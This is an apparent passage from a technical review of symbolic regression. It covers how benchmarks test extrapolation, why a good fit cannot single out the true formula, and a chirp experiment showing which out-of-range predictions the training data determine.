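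Researchers disagree about how to test these programs. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) mainly scores formulas by their error inside and strictly outside the training range, since a correct formula should stay accurate in both. *ERBench* (2026) agrees that extrapolation is the goal but argues that even out-of-range data may not distinguish between models, so it tests whether a program recovers a known equation. This test is stricter, but a formula that isn't the true one can still be useful over a limited distance.

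Many older benchmarks cover too little of each function, which makes the formula harder to recover. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) gives the example of Newton's law of gravity in the Feynman dataset, a standard collection of physics equations. Each coordinate of one body runs from 3 to 4 and each coordinate of the other from 1 to 2, so the distance between them varies only by a factor of three. The paper's own benchmark has 50 formulas at each of three levels of difficulty. It scores interpolation on the middle 90% of the data and extrapolation on the lowest and highest 5%, so the extrapolation covers a much shorter distance than in the tests on sine or the parabola.

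*Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) tests further beyond the training data, by the full width of the training range. It uses 20 formulas, each with 50 noisy training points. As the title indicates, the method re-ranks candidate formulas that a search has already found, using expectations about how they should extrapolate.

One of its targets shows why a good fit is not enough to choose between them. On the training range, from −2 to 2, a suitable cubic differs from the function 0.5e^(0.4x) − x by only about 0.001, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.045. By the formula in Proposition 1, no test on 50 such points can pick the right function more than about 52% of the time in both cases. Yet the two functions differ by about 1.1 at x = 6, the end of the test range. A program that picks the exponential must therefore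 succeed because it is biased toward that kind of formula.

The same difficulty arises with real measurements. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) used the symbolic regression program PySR to describe the outputs of a neural network trained on data from a quantum simulator. On one regression task, no formula was at once simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on new kinds of data. For one of those new kinds, R² was negative for every formula. R² was measured against the network's own predictions, so these scores show that the formulas failed to reproduce the network, not that they described the physics less accurately than it did. The chosen formula also depended on which operations the user allowed and how strongly the program favoured short formulas.

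### When the data determine a distant answer

Rocha and colleagues deliberately removed a building block that the answer needed. Their target was a chirp, a wave whose ripples get closer together with distance from the origin:

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²).

The 1,200 training points lay within a quarter circle, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. An exhaustive search whose allowed operations included sine recovered the formula from the raw coordinates. The formula's mean squared error was about 10^(−32), roughly thirty orders of magnitude smaller than that of the next distinct candidate.

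Without sine, the search returned a wrong formula with an error of 0.022 and gave no warning. The best candidate still beat the runner-up by more than the researchers' threshold, so a clear winner did not prove the formula correct. However, its error was about ten thousand times the noise floor. Comparing the remaining error with the known measurement noise is therefore a useful check, though it can only catch mistakes that show up inside the training range.

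They then asked which distant predictions the training data determine. Let u = x² + y². Training covers u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points, between 2.2 and 4 from the origin, cover u from 4.84 to 16. If f depends only on u and repeats every 2π, a test point has a known answer whenever subtracting a multiple of 2π brings its u back into the training interval. This happens in two bands:

- from 7.28 to 11.12, which has length 3.84
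- from 13.57 to 16, which has length 2.43

Together these bands make up 6.27 of the total length of 11.16, or 56.2%. Points spread evenly over the area are also spread evenly in u, and the researchers counted 56.3% of their test points in the bands.

On those points, the recovered formula had an error of about 10^(−16). The averaged predictions of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, although the target never exceeds 1 in magnitude. On the remaining 43.7% of points, the networks' error was 4.21.

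Two common warning signs, distance from the training data and disagreement among networks, were misleading. The points with determined answers were on average further from the nearest training point (1.16 against 0.82), and the six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). A system that declined to answer whenever a point was far away or the networks disagreed would have tended to reject the points whose answers were determined. Even where the networks disagreed most, their disagreement was only about a quarter of their error.

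The figure of 56.3% assumes a modeller who accepts the period of 2π but not the shape of the wave within it. The period comes from the recovered formula, because the training data cover only 0.61 of a period and never show the wave repeating. A modeller who trusts the whole formula can predict every test point, including the other 43.7%. So can a regression on sin u and cos u, which needs only two suitable exact observations. A modeller who assumes only that f depends on u, without a period, can predict none of these test points from the training values.
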